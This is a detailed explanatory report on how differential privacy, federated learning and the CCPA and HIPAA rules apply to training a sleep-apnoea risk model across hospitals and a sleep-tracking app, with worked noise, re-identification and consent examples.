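The usual way to make a count differentially private is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution, which is sharply peaked at zero. When one person can change the count by at most 1, the noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε. At ε = 0.5, that is about 2.8 people, regardless of the group's size.

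The table assumes that the model catches 80% of the people with apnoea in every group and that each group's size is already known. Even without noise, the test result would vary by chance because it covers only a sample of patients. The table compares this sampling error with the error from the noise, in percentage points.

| People with apnoea in the group | Error from noise | Error from sampling | Both together |
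|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 9 | 17 |
| 200 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 2,000 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

For a group of 200, the noise adds little to the test's existing error. For a group of 20, the measured rate could easily be 60% or 95% when the true rate is 80%, so the test could neither find a serious gap nor rule one out. These figures assume that the total contains only one full amount of noise. If each of the six organisations adds that amount to its own counts, the noise's standard deviation rises to 6.9 people, or 3.5 points for the group of 200.

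The test should use patients who were not in the training data, so that its ε does not add to the training patients' 1.26. Each person belongs to only one age band, so a full table by age uses the same ε as one count. A second table, by sex, adds its own ε to the total.

These numbers also matter for condition (a), because a company that can measure a large group's accuracy from noisy totals will struggle to show that it needs to see that group's records. Noisy totals do not work for very small groups, so a hospital has a stronger reason to run an exact test internally and report only whether it found a problem.

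### How private training affects small groups

Private training can cause the gaps that these tests measure, mainly through clipping, which takes the most influence from the people whose data would correct the model the most. In a batch of 600 people, suppose 570 belong to a majority that the model already fits well, with gradients of length 0.5, and 30 belong to a minority that it fits badly, with gradients of length 5. If the gradients within each group point the same way, the majority contributes 285 and the minority 150, about a third of the total. After clipping at a length of 1, the majority still contributes 285 but the minority only 30, less than a tenth.

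*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, 2019) shows that models trained with differential privacy lost more accuracy on groups with few examples. A private model that classified gender from photographs had a wider accuracy gap between darker and lighter faces than the ordinary version.

Later work on medical images is more encouraging. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023), by Berrada, De and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reported that private medical models built from models already trained on other images did not have larger gaps between demographic groups than ordinary ones. In *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models for medical imaging* (2024), Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues trained on more than 190,000 chest X-rays. Private training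 largely did not worsen gaps by age, sex or other illnesses, but they saw signs that difficult diagnoses and some subgroups lost more accuracy.

The better results came from large image collections and pretrained models. The sleep project has data on 60,000 people in the form of tables or signals, for which good pretrained models are harder to find, so the company cannot assume that its gaps will stay small. It should train a second version without noise, compare the two versions group by group and report the differences to the hospitals. The noise-free version is personal data and is trained on patients' records without a formal privacy guarantee, so nobody should release it. The Act also requires the company to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use and, when appropriate, its performance for specific groups. Those figures have to describe the noisy version, which is the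 one the company sells.

If the model performs badly for a group, the company could include the group's members in training batches more often. Doubling their sampling rate would roughly double their ε, from 1.26 to about 2.5, so the patients the change is meant to help would get weaker privacy than everyone else. Recruiting more patients from the group avoids this and gives the model more data to learn from. Going from 20 to 200 affected people in the test set would also cut the noise error from 14 percentage points to 1.4.

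## Training on Californians' data under the CCPA

The CCPA lets a business train a model on Californians' personal information if it gives notice and keeps to purposes people would expect. The business does not need one of the six lawful grounds that the GDPR requires. People can tell the business to stop selling their information or to limit its use of the sensitive part. In the running example, these rules apply mainly to the app company, because the Californian hospitals' patient records are exempt.

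The details are in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), which took their current form on 1 January 2026.

### What the app's notice covers

A business has to tell people, at or before collection, which categories of personal information it collects, why, how long it will keep them and whether it sells or shares them. It may not collect anything without that notice. If the app company's notice says that it records movement, heart rate and snoring "to track your sleep and improve the app", few users would take that to cover a medical product that another company sells in Europe.

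The regulations judge a purpose by what people would reasonably expect, and all five factors they list count against the app company. Users came to the app to see how they slept. The app collects a lot of intimate data. The data comes from phones at the bedside, and people who hand over data while using one product may not expect the company to use it for another. The notice did not mention training, and nothing in the app tells users that the coordinating company exists.

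A business may also use information for another disclosed purpose if that purpose is compatible with the context in which it collected the information. The regulations give fixing errors in a service the person requested as an example of a strong link between the two, and using cloud storage data to develop an unrelated facial recognition service as an example of a weak one. Training an apnoea model on sleep recordings has a stronger link than the facial recognition example, but users whose app doesn't improve as a result could fairly object.

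The safe course is to ask for consent, and the regulations require it whenever a purpose fails these tests. The company cannot hide the request in its terms of use or make people agree before they can track their sleep. A choice between "Yes" and "Ask me later" does not count, because it gives users no way to refuse. Users can withdraw consent at any time. For a use this unexpected, the CCPA's consent rules are therefore close to the GDPR's.

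California has enforced the purpose rule in a case about health information. In July 2025 the health website Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million to settle a case brought by the state's Attorney General. The Attorney General alleged, among other things, that Healthline broke the rule by giving advertisers the titles of articles that suggested a reader had a serious illness.

Neither federated learning nor differential privacy makes people more likely to expect a purpose, and computing an update still uses each person's recordings. Both techniques count at the next step, where the business has to show that the use is necessary and proportionate. Under the regulations, safeguards such as encryption and automatic deletion are a factor in that assessment.

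Asking for consent slightly weakens the privacy guarantee for the people who remain in the training set. If 3,000 of the app's 10,000 users agree, the set shrinks from 60,000 people to 53,000. With the same batch size, noise and number of steps, each person's data is used more often, and ε rises from 1.26 to about 1.4.

### Whether sending updates is a sale

When the app company sends an update that still contains personal information, how the law classifies the transfer depends on the terms of the deal. The CCPA defines a sale as a transfer to a third party for money or anything else of value, according to the statutory text that the law firm Greenberg Traurig reproduces in *Sec. 14. Definitions*. It defines "sharing" as disclosure for advertising based on people's activity across different businesses, so that term does not apply here.

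| Arrangement | Legal label | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The coordinator trains a model for the app company's own purposes, under a compliant contract | Disclosure to a service provider | Users have no right to opt out of the disclosure |
| The coordinator trains its own product and gives money, a share of revenue or a copy of the model in return | Sale | Users can opt out, and the coordinator must sign a third-party contract |
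| The coordinator trains its own product and gives nothing in return | Disclosure to a third party, which a regulator might still call a sale | The purpose and notice rules apply, and offering an opt-out is safer |
| Users deliberately direct the company to contribute their data | Not a sale | The company needs proof of a clear, separate choice |
| The update is de-identified | No personal information changes hands | The recipient takes on the duties that come with de-identified data |

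The running example is most likely a sale, because the coordinator is building its own product and the app company is unlikely to take part without getting something in return. The app company would then have to offer an opt-out link, honour opt-out signals from users' browsers and get an opt-in from users it knows are under 16.

Federated learning makes an opt-out easy to carry out. The app company drops the person's recordings from its next batch, and the coordinator never needs to know who left. The company must comply as soon as feasible, and within 15 business days at most. However, if each round takes ten seconds, 10,000 rounds take about 28 hours, so training could finish before anyone handles the request. A waiting period before the first round avoids that.

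### What a service provider may build for itself

The coordinator might prefer to be a service provider, because the app company would then not have to handle the opt-outs. This requires a contract that states a specific purpose, and "all services under this agreement" is too vague. The contract must also forbid the coordinator to sell the information and, generally, to combine it with data from other sources, and it must allow the app company to check how the coordinator uses the information. Without these terms, the coordinator is not a service provider.

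The California Privacy Protection Agency fined the retailer Tractor Supply $1.35 million, partly for disclosing personal information to other companies without the required privacy terms in its contracts, according to Privacy World's *California Privacy Agency Rolls Out New Regulations* (2025).

A service provider may use the personal information it receives from a business internally to build or improve the services it provides to that business, even if the contract doesn't mention this. It may not use the information to perform services for someone else. In the regulations' example, an email marketing firm may study how a client's customers respond to its messages, improve its service and offer the better version to everyone, but it cannot use the client's mailing list to send another client's emails.

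The coordinator could argue that its apnoea model is a service it improved by learning from the updates. That argument works only if the app company is really a customer, for example because the coordinator supplies the risk estimates shown in the app. If the model goes only to European hospitals, the coordinator is not improving a service it provides to the app company. It could still use what it learned to fix faults in its training software and sell the fixed software to others.

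The ban on combining data is awkward for federated learning because averaging the six organisations' updates combines them. The ban covers only personal information, so it matters much less if the coordinator sees only sums that no longer count as personal information. Differential privacy therefore helps, but neither technique replaces the contract. An app company that never checks what the coordinator does may lose the defence that it had no reason to suspect a breach.

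### The right to limit the use of health information

Information that a business collects and analyses about a person's health is sensitive personal information. If the app used a headband that records brain activity, the recordings would be sensitive in their own right, as neural data. People can tell a business to limit its use of sensitive information to a set of permitted purposes, and the business again has 15 business days to comply.

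Three of those purposes could matter for training. A business may provide what an average customer expects, and it may improve its own service or device. The app company can therefore use recordings to make its sleep tracker more accurate, but this purpose doesn't cover the coordinator's product, which belongs to someone else. A business may also process sensitive information for reasons other than inferring characteristics about a person.

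At each training step, the software estimates a user's apnoea risk and compares the estimate with what the user reported. This is very different from the regulations' own example, a search box for health articles. The app company could argue that training only looks for general patterns, and differential privacy strengthens that argument because the model retains little about any one user. But it does not change what the software does with the recordings. The company should offer users the right to limit and apply it to training.

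### Personal information inside an AI system

Since January 2025, as amended by AB 1008, the CCPA has stated that personal information can exist in formats including paper documents, video files and "abstract digital formats". The abstract formats include "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information", according to the law firm Baird Holm's *Privacy Regulations in California Now Extend to AI*. An earlier draft of the bill also named "the model weights of artificial neural networks", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Dropping that phrase does not exempt model weights, because the final list is open-ended.

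The trade association CCIA (2024) asked for a veto, calling the AI wording "inaccurate and misleading" and objecting that the bill never defined an AI system. In *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*, written for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, Francis, Do and Gray point out that the wording is also ambiguous. For example, it does not say how easily someone must be able to extract the information for a system to count as "capable".

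Read literally, the clause would cover the sleep model no matter how much noise was added in training, because the model outputs a risk estimate about whichever patient a doctor enters. That estimate is personal information about that patient, but it would be odd to conclude that the model contains personal information about the people it was trained on. The better reading is that AB 1008 establishes only that personal information can exist in the form of an AI model. Whether a particular model contains someone's information still depends on whether anyone could reasonably link something in it to that person. This is closer to the EDPB's position on AI models than to Hamburg's.

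### The test for de-identified data

The CCPA does not treat de-identified data as personal information. The statute sets one condition for the data and three for the business that holds it:

- Nobody could reasonably use the data to infer information about a particular consumer or otherwise link it to one.
- The business takes reasonable measures to keep it from being associated with a consumer or household.
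- It publicly commits to keep the data de-identified and not to try to re-identify anyone, except to test whether its de-identification works.
- Its contracts require every recipient to follow the same rules.

The exception for testing allows the coordinator to run the membership and reconstruction attacks that the EDPB also wants to see.

| What the coordinator holds | Is a link to a person reasonably possible? | Result |
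|---|---|---|
| Exact updates from a small network | Yes, published attacks can rebuild the records | Personal information |
| Exact sums from a small network | Yes, at least for a dishonest coordinator | Personal information |
| Noisy sums and the finished model, ε of 1.26 per person | Very unlikely | Can pass with the commitment and contracts |
| Noisy sums and the finished model, ε of 8 per person | Unclear from ε alone | Needs strong attack results |

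The limits that an ε of 1.26 places on an attacker should satisfy the first condition, but the statute sets no numerical threshold, so a regulator could disagree.

The word "infer" could be a problem, because the model's purpose is to infer things about people. A buyer could enter a training participant's age and oxygen readings and get a risk estimate. But the estimate would come from a general pattern and the readings the buyer already had, as in the EDPB's example of the bank and the new loan applicant. If this disqualified a model, it would also disqualify published medical statistics.

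The CCPA protects households as well as individuals, which is a harder problem for the app company because couples may both use a sleep app. For two people together, the ε of 1.26 doubles to about 2.5, so an attacker who was 50% sure that a couple took part could become about 93% sure. The guarantee is still meaningful, but the company should also state it for households, or keep only one person's data from each.

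Adding noise does not meet the requirements for a public promise and contracts. Everyone who holds the sums or the model must make the promise, and each hospital that buys the software must accept the contract terms. If the coordinator published the parameters for anyone to download, it would have to attach a licence with the same terms and rely on users to follow it.

Data may avoid the promise and the contracts if it falls into another category, aggregate consumer information, which relates to a group, contains no individual identities and is not reasonably linkable to any consumer or household. A noisy sum over about 600 people, or a model trained on such sums, fits that description fairly well. The main condition is the same for both categories, so a coordinator that can meet it loses little by making the commitments anyway.

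If the updates and the model pass, sending them is not a sale, and the coordinator does not have to search the model when someone asks for deletion. The notice, purpose and consent rules still apply to the recordings.

### When training requires a risk assessment

Under the regulations in force since January 2026, a business must assess privacy risks before it starts certain kinds of processing. These include selling personal information and processing sensitive information, so the app company needs an assessment whatever the model is for.

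A separate entry covers using personal information to train technology that will make significant decisions about people without real human involvement, such as decisions on loans, jobs or health care. It also covers training for facial recognition, emotion recognition, and identifying or profiling people by their bodies. A model that predicts disease from breathing and movement plausibly falls under the last group. The rule applies if the business "intends to use" the information this way, which includes letting others do so, according to Morgan Lewis' *CCPA Risk Assessment Requirements and Best Practices* (2026). The app company therefore cannot avoid the duty by leaving the training to the coordinator.

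| What the assessment must identify | In the sleep project |
|---|---|
| A specific purpose | Training a model that estimates apnoea risk; "to improve our services" is too general |
| The information used, and the minimum needed | Whether forty nights per user are necessary or ten would do |
| How the business collects, keeps and discloses it | 10,000 users, the retention period, the notices and the coordinator's role |
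| The benefits | Earlier diagnosis, and income for the company |
| The harms to privacy and their causes | Attacks on updates, membership inference, use that people did not expect |
| The safeguards | Federated learning, secure aggregation and noise |

The assessment must also record whether the business will go ahead with the processing, who supplied the information, and who reviewed and approved it. The written report needs only seven of the assessment's nine items. The regulations don't require it to include the benefits and harms, although the business still has to weigh them. Writing them down would be wise, because the assessment's stated goal is to restrict or prohibit processing whose privacy risks outweigh its benefits.

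The regulations list federated learning and differential privacy among the safeguards a business may consider, along with trusted execution environments and homomorphic encryption (which allows computation on encrypted data), but they do not certify any of these techniques. A company that wrote "we use differential privacy" without giving ε, δ and the unit of privacy would satisfy the wording of the regulations but tell a regulator almost nothing about how strong its protection is.

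The deadlines depend on when the processing starts:

- The app company must finish the assessment before the first round of training.
- For processing that began before 2026 and continues, such as the ordinary tracking of users' sleep, it has until 31 December 2027.
- For assessments done in 2026 and 2027, it must report to the agency by 1 April 2028. Later ones are due by 1 April of the following year.
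- It must review each assessment at least every three years, and update it within 45 days of a material change.

Any change that makes the safeguards less effective is material, so reducing the noise to raise ε from 1.26 to 8 would start the 45-day period. The yearly filing contains the number of assessments, the categories of information involved and a statement that an executive signs under penalty of perjury. The agency or the Attorney General can demand the full reports, which the company must send within 30 days.

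A service provider must supply the facts the app company needs for its assessment. If the coordinator is a third party and meets a CCPA threshold itself, it needs its own assessment for any personal information it handles. The company can build on a GDPR impact assessment if it adds whatever is missing.

The same regulations require some businesses to commission yearly cybersecurity audits. At the app company's revenue, the duty starts when a business processes the personal information of 250,000 people, or the sensitive information of 50,000. The app company is below both thresholds, so it needs an audit only if it earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing data.

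### Automated decisions

From 1 January 2027, a business that uses automated technology to make significant decisions must notify people beforehand, let them opt out, and explain on request how the technology reached its result. It can replace the opt-out with an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.

The rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. They do not apply if a doctor understands the model's risk score, looks at the other evidence and is free to decide differently. They would apply if the app company offered sleep consultations and let the model alone decide who gets one.

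An earlier draft would also have let people opt out of having their information used to train such technology. The final rules dropped that right, according to the law firm Coblentz. An app user who objects to training can only refuse consent, opt out of a sale or limit the use of sensitive information. The change favours developers and makes the wording of the consent request more important.

Federated learning and differential privacy do not help a business meet these duties, which protect the person being evaluated with the model. Secrecy between partners can make the duties harder to meet, because the business has to explain a result from a model that someone else trained.

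### The training-data disclosure law

AB 2013, a separate California law, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. It has applied since 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since January 2022, according to Goodwin (2026). The summary must address twelve topics, including the data's sources, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, how the developer cleaned it, and whether it contains personal or aggregate consumer information.

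The sleep model outputs a risk score, so it is not generative. If the company fine-tuned a language model into a public chatbot that explains sleep results to Californians, it would have to publish a summary of its training data. The summary would have to mention the personal information in that data even if the company had trained with noise, because the law covers the data used, not what the model retains. In a federated project, the developer would also need each participant to describe its own records.

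xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law on 29 December 2025, arguing that it forces the company to speak and to give up trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case, finding that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI appealed and could still win the case. In July the Knight Institute argued before the appeals court, in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), that the public needs more openness about these systems. In *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, CAIDP expected a ruling later in the year. xAI's trade secret argument looks weak because the law requires a general summary, though a court might see one of the twelve topics the summary must cover differently.

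In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order itself cannot cancel a state statute; only Congress or a court can do that. AB 2013 is more exposed to a challenge than the CCPA because it regulates AI developers specifically and compels them to publish information, while the CCPA's notice, purpose and opt-out rules apply to personal information whether or not anyone trains a model on it.

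## Training on patient records under HIPAA

Unlike the CCPA, HIPAA lets a hospital use PHI only in the ways its Privacy Rule permits. HHS first issued the rule in December 2000 and revised it in August 2002, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The HIPAA Privacy Rule* (2026). The rule has no permission specifically for training models, so the two Californian hospitals in the running example have to fit the project under a more general one.

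Under HIPAA, a hospital "uses" PHI when it examines or analyses it internally, and "discloses" PHI when it gives someone outside access to it. Federated learning avoids the largest disclosure, because the hospitals do not copy 20,000 patients' recordings to the coordinating company. But the hospital's computer still reads each recording to compute an update, which is a use. If the update contains PHI, sending it to the coordinator is a disclosure. The coordinator then sends the next round's model to the app company and the EU hospitals, which HIPAA does not bind, and that is also a disclosure if the model contains PHI.

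### Five routes to permission

| Route | What the coordinator may do | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's own operations | Train a model for the hospitals as their contractor | Use PHI for a product of its own |
| Signed authorisation from each patient | Whatever the form describes | Go beyond the form |
| Research under a board's waiver | Receive the PHI that the approved study needs | Reuse it for other purposes |
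| Limited data set | Use it for research, public health or the hospital's operations | Identify or contact patients |
| De-identified data | Use, combine and sell it, as far as HIPAA is concerned | Re-identify anyone, under Californian law |

**Health care operations** include assessing and improving the quality of care. A hospital could use its patients' records without asking them to train a model that decides which of them need a sleep study. The category excludes studies whose main purpose is to produce general knowledge. A contractor that serves several hospitals may combine their PHI for analyses that relate to those hospitals' operations. HIPAA calls this data aggregation, the closest thing in the rule to federated averaging. It would suit a model that the two Californian hospitals commissioned for themselves, but not one for sale in Europe.

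**Authorisation** is the most direct route for a commercial product. The form must describe the information, name who will disclose and receive it, state the purpose and give an expiry date or event. The hospital generally may not refuse treatment to someone who won't sign. Patients can revoke their authorisation in writing, but revoking it does not undo what the hospital has already done in reliance on it. As with consent under the GDPR, the people who sign may differ from those who don't.

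**Research** can proceed without authorisation if an institutional review board (an ethics committee) or a privacy board grants a waiver. The board has to find that the study poses no more than a minimal risk to privacy, and that researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver or without PHI. The board also needs a plan to protect and destroy identifiers, and written assurances against reuse. Federated learning and differential privacy make the first finding easier. Using them doesn't make product development count as research, which HIPAA defines as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A company can sponsor such a study, but a board should ask whether anyone outside the company will learn from it.

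A limited data set is PHI without 16 kinds of direct identifier, such as names, phone numbers and medical record numbers. It may keep the patient's town, full ZIP code, age and exact treatment dates. HHS created it in 2002 after hearing that the de-identification standard could hold back important research, according to its commentary in Bricker's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*. The recipient must sign a data use agreement under the terms in *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, a section of the federal regulations (eCFR). The recipient must keep to the stated uses, safeguard the data, report any breach of the agreement, bind its agents to the same terms, and not identify or contact the patients. Under Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Definition of Limited Data Set* (2015), the hospital needs no patient authorisation but must have a signed agreement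 for every outside recipient.

This route suits federated research well because an update computed from inputs stripped of the 16 identifiers can reveal no more than a limited data set would. The coordinator could therefore receive the update under a data use agreement. A recipient that HIPAA covers breaks the Privacy Rule itself if it violates the agreement, according to the National Institutes of Health (2019). The coordinator is not a covered entity, so enforcement is weaker, and the hospitals would mostly have to rely on suing for breach of contract. If they know of a pattern of violations and cannot stop it, they must end the disclosures and notify HHS.

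### When a vendor builds its own product

A hospital needs a written agreement with any contractor that becomes its business associate. The agreement must:

- list the permitted uses of PHI;
- require security safeguards and reports of any breach;
- bind subcontractors to the same restrictions;
- give HHS access to the company's records on how it uses PHI;
- require the company to return or destroy the PHI at the end, if feasible.

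The hospitals could add a data use agreement to the same document, which HHS allows.

The agreement generally cannot permit the company to do anything with PHI that the hospital itself could not do. The two exceptions are data aggregation and the company's own "proper management and administration". Some vendors read the second to include improving their products. That reading is plausible for fixing a fault in the training software but strained for a new diagnostic product sold to other customers, because the phrase more naturally describes running a business than building something to sell.

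Signing a business associate agreement therefore does not by itself solve the coordinator's problem, because the agreement covers only work for the hospitals and the coordinator is building the product for its own purposes. The usual solution is a clause that lets the coordinator de-identify the PHI and then use the result as it likes. HHS confirms in its guidance on de-identification that a business associate may do this only if its agreement authorises it, so a hospital that does not want its patients' data in commercial products can prevent this by striking out that clause.

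A second obstacle is the ban on selling PHI. A hospital may not disclose PHI in return for direct or indirect payment, including benefits in kind, unless the patient's authorisation says that the hospital is being paid. For research, however, the hospital may charge a reasonable fee for the cost of preparing and sending the data. If hospitals receive a share of revenue or a free copy of the model, and their model updates are PHI, they may have sold their patients' information.

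### The University of Chicago case

The University of Chicago gave Google several years of patient records to develop software that predicts events such as hospital readmission, and in return received a license to use the resulting models. The records had no names but kept dates of treatment, and they included doctors' notes from which the university had removed identifiers. Matt Dinerstein, a former patient, sued in 2019, arguing that Google could identify the patients using other data it holds, such as people's locations.

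In 2020 the trial judge accepted that the license could count as payment for the records, but dismissed the case because Dinerstein had not shown a financial loss. In July 2023 the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal for a different reason. It found the risk of harm too speculative for him to sue, because he had not alleged that Google had tried to identify anyone and Google's agreement with the university forbade it.

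The case suggests that private lawsuits over such projects are hard to win. It is less reassuring for the hospitals on the payment question, because HHS can enforce the ban on selling patient records without proving that any patient lost money.

### The minimum necessary rule

Even with permission, a hospital must limit the PHI it uses and discloses to what the purpose reasonably requires. Under the eCFR text, it must identify which staff need access to which categories of PHI, and it may not use a whole medical record unless it can specifically justify doing so. For routine disclosures, it can set a standard protocol, which suits federated learning because nobody could review 10,000 rounds one by one.

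In the sleep project, the training program should read only the fields the model needs, perhaps age, sex, blood pressure and the overnight signals, and not psychiatric notes or billing history. The coordinator's engineers shouldn't be able to browse patient records while maintaining the software. Federated learning reduces what the hospital discloses, but neither federated learning nor added noise reduces what the program reads inside the hospital. The minimum necessary rule does not apply to disclosures that a patient has authorised, because the authorisation form sets the limit.

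### Whether an update is PHI

Health information is PHI only if it identifies a person or could reasonably be used to identify one. HHS gives the example of a health plan report that puts its members' average age at 45. The figure comes from individual records, but it is not PHI because nobody could use it to identify a member.

An update from a large network after hundreds of training steps resembles that average. But published attacks can rebuild the rows from an exact update when a small network was trained on tables of patient data, so the hospitals should treat that update as PHI unless the inputs were already de-identified.

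Secure aggregation alone probably doesn't settle whether the coordinator is a business associate. In its 2016 guidance on cloud computing, HHS said that a company storing encrypted PHI is a business associate even if it has no key. A coordinator that receives masked updates is in a somewhat better position, because it never stores anything that a single key would unlock. But an exact sum from a small network can still reveal records, so it is more useful to ask whether what the coordinator can see after the masks cancel qualifies as de-identified. HIPAA provides two ways to show that.

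### Safe Harbor

The first method is a checklist. The hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier relating to the patient and to the patient's relatives, employers and household members:

- names;
- places smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in that area;
- all dates except the year, and exact ages over 89;
- phone and fax numbers, email addresses, web addresses and IP addresses;
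- social security, medical record, health plan, account, licence, vehicle and device numbers;
- fingerprints, voice prints and other biometric identifiers, and full-face photographs;
- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code.

The hospital must also have no "actual knowledge" that someone could identify a patient from the remaining information. For sleep recordings, the hospital would delete the date of each night, the serial number of the equipment, and probably any audio in which a patient speaks.

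HHS interprets actual knowledge narrowly. A hospital has it if it knows that the recipient has a table or algorithm that can identify patients, or if newspapers covered a patient's very unusual case, but not merely because it has read studies of re-identification. By that logic, a hospital that had only read about attacks on model updates could still use Safe Harbor, but one that had attacked its own updates and named a patient could not.

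Suppose a hospital record describes a 34-year-old with narcolepsy, a rare sleep disorder, who lives in a certain ZIP code. The hospital has 10,000 patients, spread evenly across 80 ages and 20 ZIP codes, and each ZIP code starts with one of two three-digit prefixes. Forty patients have narcolepsy, and 1,000 have some sleep disorder other than apnoea.

| Version of the record | Other patients who match, on average | Chance that nobody else matches |
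|---|---|---|
| Age 34, five-digit ZIP code, narcolepsy | 0.02 | 98% |
| Age 34, three-digit ZIP code, narcolepsy (meets Safe Harbor) | 0.24 | 78% |
| Age 30 to 44, three-digit ZIP code, narcolepsy | 3.7 | 2% |
| Age 30 to 44, three-digit ZIP code, sleep disorder other than apnoea | 94 | Almost zero |

The record in the second row meets the checklist but is still probably the only one of its kind in the hospital. A neighbour who knows the patient's age, diagnosis and hospital could pick it out and read the rest. Someone without that knowledge would find it much harder, because no public register lists people with narcolepsy. Generalising the age and diagnosis protects against the neighbour too, but it removes information that may help the model predict apnoea.

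### How often people re-identify Safe Harbor data

HHS cites estimates that the combination of birth year, sex and three-digit ZIP code is unique for about 0.04% of US residents, while the combination of full birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code is unique for more than half. Safe Harbor's limits on dates and places therefore remove most of the risk that someone could re-identify patients using public registers.

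Tests on real records partly support this. In a 2011 review of 14 re-identification attacks, El Emam, Jonker and colleagues found only one against health data that met an existing standard. That attack correctly identified 2 of about 15,000 patients, or 0.013%. In 2017, however, Sweeney, Yoo and colleagues named about a quarter of the participants they targeted in a Californian study of pollution in homes, although the data met Safe Harbor. The communities were small, and the researchers could match details of the houses against public records. The results differ so much mainly because Sweeney's team had far more useful information to match, which the Safe Harbor checklist doesn't take into account.

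The closest evidence for sleep data comes from a study of movement data. Na, Yang and colleagues reported in 2018 that an algorithm matched 94.9% of 4,720 American adults to their own records in a survey that had removed the standard identifiers. It used activity readings summed over 20 minutes and basic demographic details. An attacker needs a second recording of the same person with a name attached. Few people have such recordings, but a company that runs a sleep-tracking app has them for its users. If the Californian hospitals released Safe Harbor recordings to the app company, it might identify those of its users who were also patients. Federated learning would let the hospitals help train a model without releasing the recordings.

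### Expert determination

Under the second method, an expert with suitable statistical knowledge and experience must determine that the risk is "very small" that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the information, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The expert must document the methods and results. HHS requires no particular degree, but it would review the expert's training and experience in an investigation.

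There is no numerical threshold for "very small", and HHS sets no minimum group size for tables either. Its guidance describes an expert who asks three things about each piece of information:

- whether it stays the same over time, as a birth date does and a blood glucose reading does not;
- whether a source that gives names also contains it;
- how far it sets one patient apart from others.

HHS gives laboratory values as an example of low risk because, although they can single out a patient, they rarely appear in sources that many people can see. By the same reasoning, an overnight oxygen trace also seems low risk. The EDPB's draft on anonymity is stricter about records that single out one person, so the same file could count as de-identified in California and as personal data in France.

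HIPAA also lets the hospital keep a code that links a de-identified record back to the patient, if the code is not derived from information about the patient and the hospital doesn't disclose the code or how to reverse it. Some experts certify data as de-identified only for a limited period, because computing power and available data change. Data already released does not automatically lose its de-identified status when the period ends, but the hospital needs a new assessment before it releases more.

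HIPAA no longer restricts data de-identified by either method. California requires contracts that sell or license de-identified patient information to state that the data includes such information, forbid re-identification, and allow further disclosure only to recipients bound by the same terms.

### Whether an expert could rely on differential privacy

HHS's guidance could allow differential privacy. It accepts perturbation, in which the expert replaces values with slightly different ones, such as an age within two years of the true one. Adding noise to a sum of gradients is a more rigorous version of the same idea. The guidance also lets an expert use other methods.

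Published expert opinion is divided. In a 2013 review of differential privacy for health data, Dankar and El Emam called the theoretical nature of the privacy parameter ε the method's most severe limitation, because it makes it hard to tell patients how well a given value protects them. In 2018, Nissim, Bembenek and colleagues turned the US student privacy law into a mathematical definition and proved that differential privacy meets it. That law's test differs from HIPAA's, so the proof doesn't transfer directly.

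Dankar and El Emam's objection is now weaker, because an expert can convert ε into limits on what an attacker learns. The expert has to do this for each anticipated recipient. The table extends the earlier example of a journalist who initially sees a 0.1% chance that a certain person's records were in the training data, again ignoring δ.

| Situation | ε | Suspicion rises to, at most |
|---|---|---|
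| A buyer examines the finished model | 1.26 | 0.35% |
| The patient also uses the sleep app | 2.5 | 1.2% |
| The coordinator colludes with the other five organisations | 3.5 | 3.2% |
| The project had trained with much less noise | 8 | 75% |

An expert could reasonably call the first two "very small". The third depends on how likely collusion is, and an expert can weigh that because HIPAA's test concerns anticipated recipients. As under the GDPR, an ε of 8 would also call for strong attack results. In every case, the expert should also check the training code.

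HIPAA expressly permits a hospital to use PHI to create de-identified information, whether or not the hospital will use the result itself. If the noisy updates qualify as de-identified, the hospital arguably needs no other permission to compute them, even for a vendor's commercial product. The equivalent finding matters less under the GDPR, because anonymising data is itself processing that needs a lawful ground.

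The argument has weak points because the drafters were thinking of datasets with identifiers removed, and HHS doesn't appear to have applied the permission to model training. The noise also has to be added before anything leaves the hospital's control. If the coordinator adds it, the hospital has already disclosed an exact update. For two hospitals with a commercial partner, a sensible plan is to have each hospital add its own noise under secure aggregation, obtain a written expert determination covering the summed updates and the finished model, and seek a research waiver as a backup.

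### How existing hospital networks arranged permission

Networks that keep patient records in place have used several of HIPAA's usual legal routes for training on them. Their contracts are rarely public, but published descriptions show the legal basis.

- **Research with a board's approval.** EXAM, a 2021 project by Dayan, Roth and colleagues, trained a model across 20 institutions to predict how much oxygen Covid patients would need. Ethics boards reviewed it, and the board for the Mass General Brigham hospitals waived patients' consent.
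- **Public health.** In the Food and Drug Administration's Sentinel network, which monitors the safety of medicines, insurers and health systems run the agency's programs on their own data and return summaries. HIPAA allows disclosures to public health authorities, but a company developing a product can't use that permission for its own ends.
- **De-identified records in a closed environment.** Mayo Clinic Platform lets outside developers work with de-identified records inside systems that Mayo controls, an arrangement it calls "data behind glass".

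EXAM is the closest precedent for the sleep project, but the sleep company plans from the start to sell the result. Mayo's arrangement is the more cautious template for commercial work because the hospital keeps control of the data even after de-identifying it.

### Changes to the security and privacy rules

HIPAA's Security Rule applies to every computer that handles electronic PHI, including the server that runs local training. Some of its specifications are currently "required" and others "addressable". A hospital that documents its reasons may replace an addressable specification, such as encryption, with a reasonable alternative or leave it out.

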